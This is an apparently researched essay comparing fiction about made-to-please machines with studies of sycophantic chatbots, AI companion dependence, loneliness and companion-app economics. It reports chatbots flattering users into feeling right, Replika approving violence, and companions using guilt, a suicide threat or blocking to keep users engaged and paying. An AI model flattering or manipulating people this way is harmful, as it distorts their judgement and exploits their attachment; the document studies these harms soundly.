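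In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel in which Reddit users had found them at fault. Each read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

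Flattery raised people's belief that they were in the right by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined quarrels and by 1.04 points in the real ones. It lowered their willingness to make amends by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined quarrels and by 0.49 points, or about 10 per cent, in the real ones. In messages to the other person, 75 per cent of participants apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50 per cent after a flattering one.

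People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering model more, and those who discussed a real quarrel with it were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Making a reply warm or machine-like had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling them that a human had written it also had no detectable effect on either, although they gave higher ratings when told this.

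Nathanael shares the participants' taste, since he prefers Olimpia's silence to Clara's frankness. The flattering replies also mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often than the disapproving ones. Olimpia never mentions Clara, and Nathanael throws Clara's letters aside while looking for a ring to give the automaton.

But the events come in a different order. Nathanael insults Clara before he falls for Olimpia, and he then throws himself at Clara's feet to ask forgiveness. He later looks at Olimpia through a spyglass that seems to bewitch him, so his neglect of Clara may have causes other than flattery. Hoffmann shows a vain man choosing a flatterer, so he foresaw the preference for flattery more clearly than the effect found in the experiments, where flattery made ordinary people less ready to apologise.

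### Later experiments

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference they found may come from the disapproving replies, which could have persuaded people to apologise. They explain that they left one out because people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, which set out several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot were no more willing to blame the other person, and no worse at seeing that person's perspective, than those who talked to the neutral one. This fits poorly with Cheng's result but does not overturn it, because blaming someone else is different from being unwilling to apologise.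 Also, if people hear neutrality as approval, the two chatbots may have had much the same effect.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' main study, most of the 1,364 participants discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those with the flattering chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment with 592 people, one flattering conversation made people expect to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them. "The Sandman" fits this result better than it fits the one about apologies. After a few conversations with Olimpia, Nathanael dismisses his loyal friend Sigismund as cold and prosaic.

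In Hoffmann's "The Sandman", Sigismund tries to warn Nathanael that he is in love with a wooden doll. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a modern version of that warning on 2,610 people, who each talked to a flattering chatbot about a real quarrel. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI. Two more groups saw a banner that also said the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and one of these banners mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

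The plain disclosure had no detectable effect. The fuller warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. They did not reliably change how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends, and people felt just as well understood as before. Every group talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment tested the warnings but did not repeat Cheng's original comparison.

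### Flattery in a companion app

All these experiments used chatbots that the researchers had set up, and participants had no long relationship with them. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied Replika itself, using 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users had posted on the app's largest Reddit forum between March 2017 and March 2023. Two researchers developed a list of harmful behaviours from a sample of 2,000, and GPT-4o applied it to the rest. It found harmful behaviour in about 29 per cent of the excerpts.

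| Harmful behaviour | Share of harmful cases | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Unwanted sexual advances, simulated assaults, encouragement of crime |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Indifference, control, manipulation, infidelity |
| Misinformation | 18.7% | False statements about the world or about the app |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Insults and prejudiced opinions |
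| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging these or making light of them |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Spying on the user, or appearing to |

Zhang and colleagues include flattery in their second classification, which sorts harms by the app's role, but give it no separate category in the first. They call Replika a perpetrator when it starts the harmful behaviour and carries it out, and an instigator when it encourages the user to do so. If the user starts the behaviour, Replika is a facilitator when it helps and an enabler when it approves or fails to object.

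Some of the enabling is crude flattery. When a user praised the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, Replika replied, "I love him too". When another asked whether it was all right to hit a brother with a belt, it approved. It also responded enthusiastically to a suicidal remark.

Zhang and colleagues call this uncritical agreement "algorithmic conformity", and they found it even when users criticized themselves. When someone wrote "I am a hot mess", Replika agreed. Herbie would have disagreed, because he tells each listener what they hope to hear. An app that copies the user's opinion will please people who think well of themselves but may hurt those who don't.

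The excerpts can't show how common flattery was, because people tend to post screenshots of startling replies and compliments are seldom startling. Some users did complain of Replika's "positivity bias". The excerpts do show how often the app failed to please in those years. Indifference made up 13 per cent of the harmful cases, including one in which a user mentioned a daughter's bullying and Replika remarked that it was Monday. Hoffmann's Olimpia and Asimov's Herbie never slip like this, and neither writer imagined a flatterer that was bad at flattery.

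### When is approval support?

People flatter one another too, often for good reasons. Clara hid her boredom with Nathanael's writing because she was fond of him. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised this point against Cheng's study in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* in July 2026. In passages quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng argued that online comments and expert answers may be a poor guide to real-life conversation, in which people are also likely to be sycophantic. A less sycophantic model might also seem less empathetic, and fewer people might want to use it.

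Cheng and colleagues replied, in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, that the right comparison depends on the role the AI plays. They had compared models with outsiders with no stake in the quarrel, because people often treat AI as an objective outside opinion. They left open whether close friends would agree with the user more or less often than strangers do. That question is important for companion apps, because someone who has designed an AI girlfriend is unlikely to want a neutral outsider.

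In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people who used a flattering chatbot felt better after their conversations than people who used a neutral one, and they increasingly felt that the chatbot understood them. But they did not feel better understood by other people or become humbler about their own opinions. The researchers had looked for both benefits because support from other people often brings them.

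Cheng found that flattery had the same effect on people's judgement whether replies were warm or machine-like. The problem was therefore the verdict and not the warmth, which suggests that support becomes sycophancy when the verdict is undeserved. If a man tells his companion that he shouted at his sister for arriving late, "That sounds like a miserable evening" is support whatever happened, but "You had every right" is support only if he did. The companion could also ask what the sister said before it offers a verdict, much as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest in their study of warning labels. Developers may find warmth and sycophancy hard to separate. The same study cites a 2026 paper in *Nature* which reports that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

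The man can test his companion by starting a new conversation and describing the quarrel as his sister would. If it takes the speaker's side both times, its verdict probably depends on who is asking. Lanning and Bogert unintentionally run a version of this test when they put the same question to Herbie together. The man's test is not conclusive, because each account leaves out different facts and an honest adviser might reasonably side with each speaker. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues warn more generally that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from related behaviour and that researchers have neglected how people perceive it.

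After Olimpia is exposed as an automaton in Hoffmann's story, nervous lovers begin testing their own partners. They ask them to sing a little out of time, to knit or play with the lapdog during readings, and to say things that only a thinking person would say. Some couples grow closer as a result and others quietly part.

Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often praised its objective advice.

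## Did fiction foresee dependence?

Dependence on a companion means use that a person finds hard to reduce, or that displaces other people, along with distress when the companion is unavailable. Someone can prefer a flattering companion without depending on it. Three stories differ on where dependence comes from and whether it does harm.

### A prisoner, a housewife and an archaeologist

Rod Serling wrote "The Lonely" for the first season of *The Twilight Zone* in 1959. James Corry is serving fifty years alone on an asteroid for a killing that he says was self-defence. Allenby, the captain of the supply ship, takes pity on him and leaves him a robot woman called Alicia. Corry calls her a lie and pushes her away, but relents when she cries. Eleven months later he writes in his diary that she has learned to love the things he loves, and that he sometimes hears his own words coming from her.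 Then Allenby returns with a pardon. The ship can take only Corry and fifteen pounds of luggage, but Corry refuses to leave without Alicia. Allenby shoots her in the face, exposing the wires, and tells Corry that he is leaving behind only loneliness.

In Asimov's "Satisfaction Guaranteed" (1951), Claire Belmont reluctantly agrees to test Tony, a handsome household robot, while her husband is away. She thinks she is dull and plain. Tony redecorates the house and helps her with her clothes and hair. On the last evening he embraces her in front of an uncurtained window, so that the women whose opinion she fears will see her with a handsome stranger and envy her. Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist from "Liar!", explains that Tony was obeying the First Law, because Claire's low opinion of herself was an injury he had to prevent. By then Claire has fallen in love with him. The company decides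 to redesign the model, and Calvin remarks that women can fall in love even though machines can't.

Maria Schrader's film *I'm Your Man* (2021) also concerns a product trial. Alma, an archaeologist in Berlin, lives for three weeks with Tom, a robot built as her ideal partner, and must then advise whether to allow such robots. She falls for him, sends him away, and recommends against them. She argues that people who get everything they want from a machine will have no reason to face ordinary people, endure conflict, or change. Then she goes to look for Tom. Another tester, an older man whom people have always avoided, has told her he has never been so happy.

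Serling presents the need for a companion as a result of isolation. Asimov's robot meets one need but creates another, and Alma thinks being satisfied is dangerous.

### Relief from loneliness

Alicia does make Corry less lonely, and experiments suggest that this part of the story is realistic, at least over short periods. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people rate their loneliness on a hundred-point scale before and after a fifteen-minute activity. Among 54 people who talked to an AI companion, the average fell from about 34 to 27. Among 46 who talked to another person, it fell from 38 to 31. Watching YouTube made no clear difference, and sitting alone doing nothing raised loneliness from 41 to 46. The companion's effect was 0.25 standard deviations, which is small. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much scores vary from person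 to person.)

In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to a companion for fifteen minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Each session lowered loneliness by about six points on average, or 0.20 standard deviations. The comparison group's loneliness also gradually fell, possibly because the daily questions felt like a form of attention. Right after their sessions, the companion's users were about five points less lonely than the comparison group, and this gap did not grow during the week. This is consistent with each session giving some short-lived relief, without the benefits accumulating.

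De Freitas and colleagues also tested what produced the relief. They instructed the same language model to act as either a caring companion or a terse assistant. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant. People rated how "heard" they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant, and feeling heard explained more of the difference in loneliness than how well the chatbot conversed.

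Users' own accounts are more positive than these modest figures. In *Chatbots as Social Companions*, Guingrich and Graziano (2023) surveyed 82 regular Replika users, recruited through Reddit, and 135 people who did not use a companion app. Users rated how their Replika had affected them, and non-users rated how they imagined one would, on a scale from 1 (very harmful or very bad) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (very helpful or very good).

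| Question | Users' average | Non-users' average |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on social interactions | 5.16 | 3.86 |
| Effect on relationships with family and friends | 4.84 | 3.80 |
| Effect on self-esteem | 5.57 | 4.15 |
| Whether depending on it a lot would be good or bad | 3.91 | 2.29 |

Almost no user reported harm on any of the first three questions. Users saw the largest benefit in self-esteem, which Tony also improves in Claire, but they rated dependence as close to neutral. In written answers, some said Replika had made them better communicators or helped them recover from trauma.

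Most people who disliked Replika would have stopped using it before they could answer a survey of regular users, so the sample probably overstates the benefits. But the non-users were guessing, and people tend to underestimate the benefits. Before spending fifteen minutes with an AI companion, participants in a study by De Freitas and colleagues expected to end up lonelier and less connected than they did.

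Users can also be mistaken about what helps them. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports that most of the young adults in the study thought their AI partners had improved their well-being. One said his companion helped him manage stress, and he had since stopped taking his medication and left therapy. He may have been right to stop, but his satisfaction with the companion is not evidence that he was.

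Longer trials have found smaller effects on loneliness. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

### Why heavy users are lonelier

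Heavy chatbot users tend to be lonelier than light users, and people often cite this as evidence that chatbots cause loneliness. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, found this pattern in a joint MIT and OpenAI trial. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation.

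People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it. The coefficients were small (0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socialising and 0.10 for dependence), and loneliness at the start predicted loneliness at the end far better than use did. Everyone in the trial also spent much less time with the chatbot than Corry did with his companion. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28.

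Fang's team chose the type of chatbot at random but let people decide how long to talk, so these results cannot show that longer use caused the loneliness. Heavy users could be lonelier on average even if the app helped every one of them, because lonely people may use it more. Suppose a companion app lowers each heavy user's loneliness score by 5 points and leaves other people's scores unchanged. Of 100 lonely people, who would each score 60 without the app, 60 become heavy users. Of 100 contented people, who would each score 20, only 20 do. The heavy users then average 45 points, and everyone else averages about 33.

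Fang and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for what happens during the month. A woman whose boyfriend leaves her in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. Loneliness and chatbot use can also increase each other. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites earlier research in which people turned to AI companions because they were lonely, and continued use seemed to deepen their disconnection from others.

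The effects of the randomly assigned conditions fit the stories poorly. In all three stories, attachment grows out of intimacy. After adjusting for time spent, people in the trial who had personal conversations became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Those with the engaging voice became less dependent than those who typed. The voice comparison is weaker because people with the engaging voice also talked for longer (6.2 minutes a day against 4.4), so adjusting for time compares groups that may differ in more than the voice they were given. Since everyone used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT was better or worse than four weeks without it.

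### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

Two British trials came closer to the question by randomly varying how hard the chatbot tried to form a relationship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a pattern in the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-70B that went with humour, claims of feeling and interest in the user. By adding or subtracting different amounts of it, they produced five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to intensely friendly. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

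At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions much more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But signs of attachment increased. People with the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Their sense that the chatbot understood them was higher than in the other groups, but it declined.

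At the end, participants could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot, which took extra time, and 44 per cent did. Kirk and colleagues also found that 45 per cent had come to like their chatbot more and feel sadder about parting from it, as Corry does. Another 23 per cent had come to want it more while liking it less, a pattern that in severe forms is typical of addiction. Relationship-seeking versions produced about one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them instead of a cold version. When the conversations were also about personal and emotional matters, the figure was one in 11. These people were not addicts, however. They were classified by two trends in their feelings over a month of short conversations.

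The stories don't show this separation between wanting and liking. Corry and Claire both grow fonder of their robots as they come to need them, and Alma falls for Tom because she enjoys being with him. None of them grows bored with a companion and still finds it hard to give up.

In *I'm Your Man*, Tom begins by telling Alma her eyes are like mountain lakes, which puts her off, and he learns to be less effusive. This does anticipate another result, that attachment in Kirk's trial was highest with a moderately relationship-seeking AI and lower with the most intense one. The typical commercial model of 2025 was already closer to that moderate level than to either extreme, and models had been growing more relationship-seeking since 2023.

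Four weeks of this made no measurable difference to people's mental or social health. The estimated effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month in very slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

### What a few weeks can settle

With random assignment in a large trial, about as many people will go through a breakup in one group as in another, so a difference between the groups is probably due to the chatbot. Kirk's trial therefore gives good evidence that a chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour causes attachment, and that it has little effect on the average person's health over a month.

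These trials can't show what happens to a person after three years with the same companion. Most of the volunteers were not looking for a partner, and they talked to a chatbot because researchers had asked them to. Someone who downloads Replika after a divorce may respond differently, but no ethics board would let researchers test this by randomly assigning people to form a romantic attachment.

Trials of this size can also miss rare harms. If four weeks of use caused a crisis in one person in a thousand, a trial with 981 participants would have a 37 per cent chance of including no such case. If one did occur, researchers could not tell from that case alone whether the chatbot was responsible. So a trial could find no average harm even if the chatbot seriously harmed a few people, and individual tragedies can't show that the average user is worse off.

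### Would seeing the wires help?

When Allenby shoots Alicia, he assumes Corry is attached to her because Corry has forgotten she is a robot. Corry replies only that he must remember he is leaving loneliness behind, and Serling leaves open whether Corry is cured.

The evidence suggests he would not be. De Freitas and colleagues told some participants that their chatbot was a person. Among the 32 who believed it, loneliness fell by 0.30 standard deviations, not much more than the 0.25 among people who knew they were talking to AI. For *Digital Companionship* (2026), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 202 people who used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 users at length. Many had formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had real human qualities, and they valued some of its inhuman ones, such as constant availability and endless tolerance.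 Corry's diary, in which he can't decide whether he and Alicia are man and woman or man and machine, describes their position better than the scene in which Allenby shoots her.

Serling was more perceptive about why Corry finds it hard to leave. Corry first warms to Alicia when she cries, and at the end he pleads for her as someone he can't abandon. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues found something similar in *Too Human and Not Human Enough* (2022), a study of 582 posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum between 2017 and 2021. Some users had become emotionally dependent on Replika in a way that resembled dependence on another person. They felt it had its own needs and emotions and that they had a duty to look after it, which people seldom feel towards a video game or a social network.

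Of the forms of emotional over-reliance that *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined, seeing the AI as a genuine companion occurred most often alongside harm. Some users were upset when the companion did not give them the attention they expected, and some worried that they had not returned its care enough.

The fiction partly matches how the apps work. In both, a machine appears to suffer and its owner feels responsible, but the fiction does not show why a company might want its product to seem to suffer. The forum posts can't establish how common the experience is, since Laestadius and colleagues selected posts about mental health from a forum of committed users. Feeling needed may also do some people good. One user in Guingrich and Graziano's survey wrote that time devoted to caring for a Replika had "probably prevented me from committing suicide twice". The same sense of duty can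 make it painful when a company alters the companion, as Luka did in 2023.

### Do satisfied users give up on other people?

Alma's warning is about whole societies over many years, and no experiment has tested it. But researchers have tested smaller claims that would have to be true if she were right.

One fear is that people will come to prefer the machine. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found in an experiment that a month of daily, open-ended conversation with AI made people more inclined to discuss personal matters with AI and less inclined to do so with other people. This supports Alma's fear, though the experiment measured preferences, not whom people later talked to. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study of flattery, attitudes changed but habits did not. Some of the young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said they preferred AI relationships.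 One explained that AI is almost always positive, which is close to the reason Alma expects people to prefer it.

Another claim is that companion users see less of other people. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so and were more likely to use it for companionship. In the second survey, people more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

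The effect was very small. A person whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route. The direction is also uncertain, because the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside well-being. Someone might have turned to Character.AI because they had moved to a new city and knew nobody. The intensive users were also less likely to answer the second survey, so the people most like Corry may be missing. Of those who did answer, 108, or about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots altogether, which none of the three stories would lead a reader to expect.

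The best evidence that AI displaces human contact comes from users who weren't looking for companionship. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants and checked for messages sent from other devices. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only about 3 per cent of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection.

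Those who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and reported seeing people in person more often. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Their general mood did not improve. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. More people dropped out of the one-day group than the two-week group (26 per cent against 14), which makes the small difference less certain, though the result held when the researchers corrected for the uneven dropout.

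This trial supports Alma's conclusion but not her reasoning. She expects people to withdraw because an ideal partner satisfies their desire for love. In the trial, people seem to have lost some contact with others because a machine answered everyday questions, such as one about a recipe that they might otherwise have asked a sister. Fiction about made-to-please companions concentrated on romance, which makes a more interesting film than help of this kind.

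The trial also provides little evidence about people who are already dependent. Of those in the two-week group who completed the trial, 81 per cent avoided AI for the full two weeks. But the trial included only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it would have excluded someone as dependent as Corry.

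## Did fiction foresee the commercial incentives?

When Claire Belmont falls in love with her household robot in Asimov's "Satisfaction Guaranteed", the manufacturer decides to redesign the model. Companion apps earn money from continued use, through subscriptions, paid extras and advertising, so their makers can profit from the kind of attachment that Asimov's manufacturer saw only as a problem. Four later stories differ greatly in how much they deal with this incentive.

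### Four fictional sellers

In Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a 1978 BBC radio comedy that he turned into a novel the next year, the Sirius Cybernetics Corporation fits its products with "Genuine People Personalities". Its doors enjoy opening and closing, and its shipboard computer is so cheerful that one of the crew threatens it with an axe. The corporation's marketing division describes a robot as "Your Plastic Pal Who's Fun to Be With".

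Douglas Adams saw that a manufacturer might give a machine a personality to help sales, whether or not the machine needed one. But his Sirius Cybernetics Corporation never learns from its customers, who find its cheerful doors maddening only after they have paid for them. A subscriber who finds a companion app maddening can cancel, so the app's maker has a reason to find out which remarks people like. If Sirius had recorded what made people linger in doorways, it would have made doors that were more charming and delayed people longer.

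Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013) nearly leaves out the company that sells the companion. Theodore, a lonely man in the middle of a divorce, buys an operating system that its maker, Element Software, advertises as a consciousness. After he answers a few set-up questions and a voice called Samantha starts talking, the company mostly disappears from the film. It never sends him a bill or offers him an upgrade, although Samantha has read all his email and could presumably use it to sell him things.

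*Her* resembles companion apps in that a man loves a voice that a company sold him, but Samantha's charm has nothing to do with how the company earns its money. Late in the film, Theodore learns that she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them, which he takes as infidelity. Someone would have to pay for the computing behind all those conversations. The film removes that expense when Samantha and the other systems write an upgrade that lets them run without matter, shortly before they all leave.

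Denis Villeneuve's *Blade Runner 2049* (2017) presents the companion as a commercial product. K, a policeman who is himself artificial, lives with Joi, a hologram made by the Wallace Corporation. Her advertisement promises everything the buyer wants to see and hear. K spends a bonus on a paid extra, a handheld projector that lets her leave the flat with him. Joi tells him that he is special and so should have a name, and she calls him Joe. After he has lost her, a giant hologram advertising the same product calls him "a good Joe".

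After that, K can't tell whether Joi loved him or said what she says to every customer. A Replika user might have the same doubt, and in Villeneuve's film it arises because a company sells Joi. He doesn't show how the Wallace Corporation learned what lonely men like to hear, or whether it earns more when K stays in with Joi. The film therefore matches companies' motive for selling a flattering companion, but not the way they train one.

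*Mrs. Davis* (2023), a television series by Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof, comes closest to depicting the commercial incentives. Most of humanity takes advice from an algorithm through an earpiece. The algorithm sends a nun called Simone to look for the Holy Grail, and she learns why in the last episode. A programmer wrote the software as an app for Buffalo Wild Wings, an American restaurant chain, and included a line to the effect that complete customer satisfaction was the Holy Grail, which the algorithm took literally. The algorithm also tells Simone that its users engage more when they hear what they want to hear than when they hear the truth.

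In this series, a business sets a target for pleasing customers, and software pursues it in ways that nobody at the business intended. This resembles what happened when OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to its training. But the algorithm no longer sells chicken wings, and no company profits from its hold over people. The series was also an easy prediction on Arb's scale of difficulty, because by April 2023 Replika was about six years old and Chai had published its experiments with users' behaviour.

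### What each kind of revenue rewards

A subscription brings in the same amount whether the customer talks for ten minutes a month or ten hours a day, but more conversation costs the company more in computing. Its most profitable subscriber is therefore someone who is too fond of the companion to cancel but seldom talks to it. This gives the company more reason to encourage attachment than conversation. Subscriptions also give it a reason to reserve the most wanted features for paying customers, as Replika does with romance.

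Companies earn money from paid extras when a user wants something the free version withholds. A company that sells such extras, as Replika does with gifts and unblurred selfies, gains if the companion makes users want them. In the *Black Mirror* episode "Be Right Back" (2013), Martha first exchanges text messages with an imitation of her dead partner, then moves on to phone calls after giving the software more of his recordings. The imitation then mentions a further level, experimental and expensive, which turns out to be an artificial body. The episode is a mechanism match for paid extras because the companion uses the customer's affection to make the sale.

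An app that carries advertising earns more the longer people use it, or at least the more advertisements they see. Character.AI introduced advertising in mid-2025. Shortly before, *Black Mirror* had broadcast "Common People", in which a company keeps a woman's damaged brain working for a monthly fee, and customers on the cheapest plan recite advertisements mid-conversation. The woman is human and was not made to please anyone, so the episode is only marginally relevant here. By 2025 its writers could also have taken the idea from streaming services.

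These incentives can favor different outcomes. Chai measured the length of conversations and whether people were still using the app a month later. A company that relies on advertising might care more about conversation length, and one that relies on subscriptions might care more about retention.

### Saying goodbye

A good place to look for such motives is in how apps respond when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, recorded how six widely downloaded apps, including Replika, Character.AI and Chai, responded to 1,200 farewells. About 40% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. Some companions said it was too soon to go or that they needed the user. Others mentioned a selfie the user hadn't seen yet, demanded to know where the user was going, or ignored the goodbye, and a few described grabbing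 the user by the arm.

One of the six, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this. Its record shows that developers can build a language-model companion that says goodbye politely instead of trying to keep the user from leaving.

The team then tested such replies in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. After saying goodbye, people who received a manipulative reply engaged with the chatbot up to fourteen times as much as people who received a plain one. The absolute increase was less dramatic, because people normally send almost nothing after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect, as some people stayed to see the selfie and others to object.

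In a final experiment, the same tactics made people feel manipulated. They became more inclined to quit the app and criticize it, and they thought its maker was at greater legal risk. Needy and coercive messages produced the strongest backlash. Using these tactics seems bad for a company that sells subscriptions, since the few extra minutes of use bring in no money and the company risks a cancellation. A company that sells advertisements earns money from those minutes immediately, and may not notice the customers it loses until months later.

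Unlike people in an experiment, the 16 people Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had a relationship to lose. All had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and nearly all were between 18 and 25. The interviews lasted about an hour each, and most participants also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again years later for the study, it told her that it had missed her. When a man complained that he was tired of studying, his companion wondered in reply whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. When another woman tried to leave a jealous Character.AI character, it threatened to kill itself.

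Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. One user in the study said the $40 he paid was worth it, partly because his companion understood what it was like to be autistic in an unsympathetic family. The companion had told him that its own family was unsympathetic too.

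The clearest link to revenue came from a woman who used the app BIMOBIMO. When she quarrelled with her AI boyfriend, he would angrily block her. She then used up her free daily messages trying to win him back, and had to pay for more. Douglas Adams joked about this kind of business in a later part of *Hitchhiker's*, where the complaints division is the only part of the Sirius Cybernetics Corporation that makes a consistent profit.

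The rest of the study is weaker evidence of a commercial motive, because Chen and Hiniker saw what the companions wrote but not why the companies built them that way. Another user had based the suicidal character on a mentally ill character in a book, and a model good at staying in role might have produced the threat without any training for engagement. Five of the sixteen participants were dating general assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, which are not sold as romantic companions. Some participants had written publicly about their relationships, so they may have had more dramatic stories than most users. The interviews show that companions do these things, but De Freitas's audit is a better guide to how often.

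### Two hours a day for 44 cents a month

Character.AI held people's attention but still lost money. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from a sworn declaration that its chief executive, Colin M. Adams, gave a Delaware bankruptcy court on 13 October 2026. The app had about 12 million monthly users, and active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. It took in $5.3 million in revenue in August 2026 and was making an operating loss of $8 million to $9 million a month.

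The table divides these sums by 12 million users. Costs are the revenue plus the loss. The computing figure comes from PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026), which reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August. That averages $7.0 million a month, though August's bill may have been higher or lower.

| | Monthly total | Per monthly user |
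|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $2.8 million | $0.23 |
| Advertising | $2.5 million | $0.21 |
| All revenue | $5.3 million | $0.44 |
| Computing (January–August average) | $7.0 million | $0.58 |
| All operating costs | $13.3–14.3 million | $1.11–1.19 |
| Operating loss | $8–9 million | $0.67–0.75 |

The average Character.ai user brought in 44 cents and cost the company more than a dollar. Computing alone cost more than all the revenue, so the company would have lost about $1.7 million a month even if it had paid nothing for staff, lawyers or marketing. These figures support *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026), which reports that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

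If every monthly user talked for two hours a day, or 60 hours in a 30-day month, the company earned about 0.7 cents per hour of conversation and spent about 1 cent on computing. But the two-hour average may cover only the days when people opened the app. Someone who opened it on ten days would then have talked for 20 hours, and the company would have earned 2.2 cents per hour and spent 2.9. In both cases, computing cost about a third more than the company earned. Rijo also points out that the chief executive did not make clear whether the figures were from before or after the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats.

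Most of the loss came from people who paid nothing. At the $9.99 a month the company has charged for a subscription, $2.8 million would come from about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3 per cent of users, though there could be more if many paid a discounted price. Even at three cents an hour, a subscriber would have to talk for eleven hours a day before the computing cost as much as the fee. The other 11.7 million people brought in only advertising revenue, which came to 36 cents for every dollar the company spent on computing.

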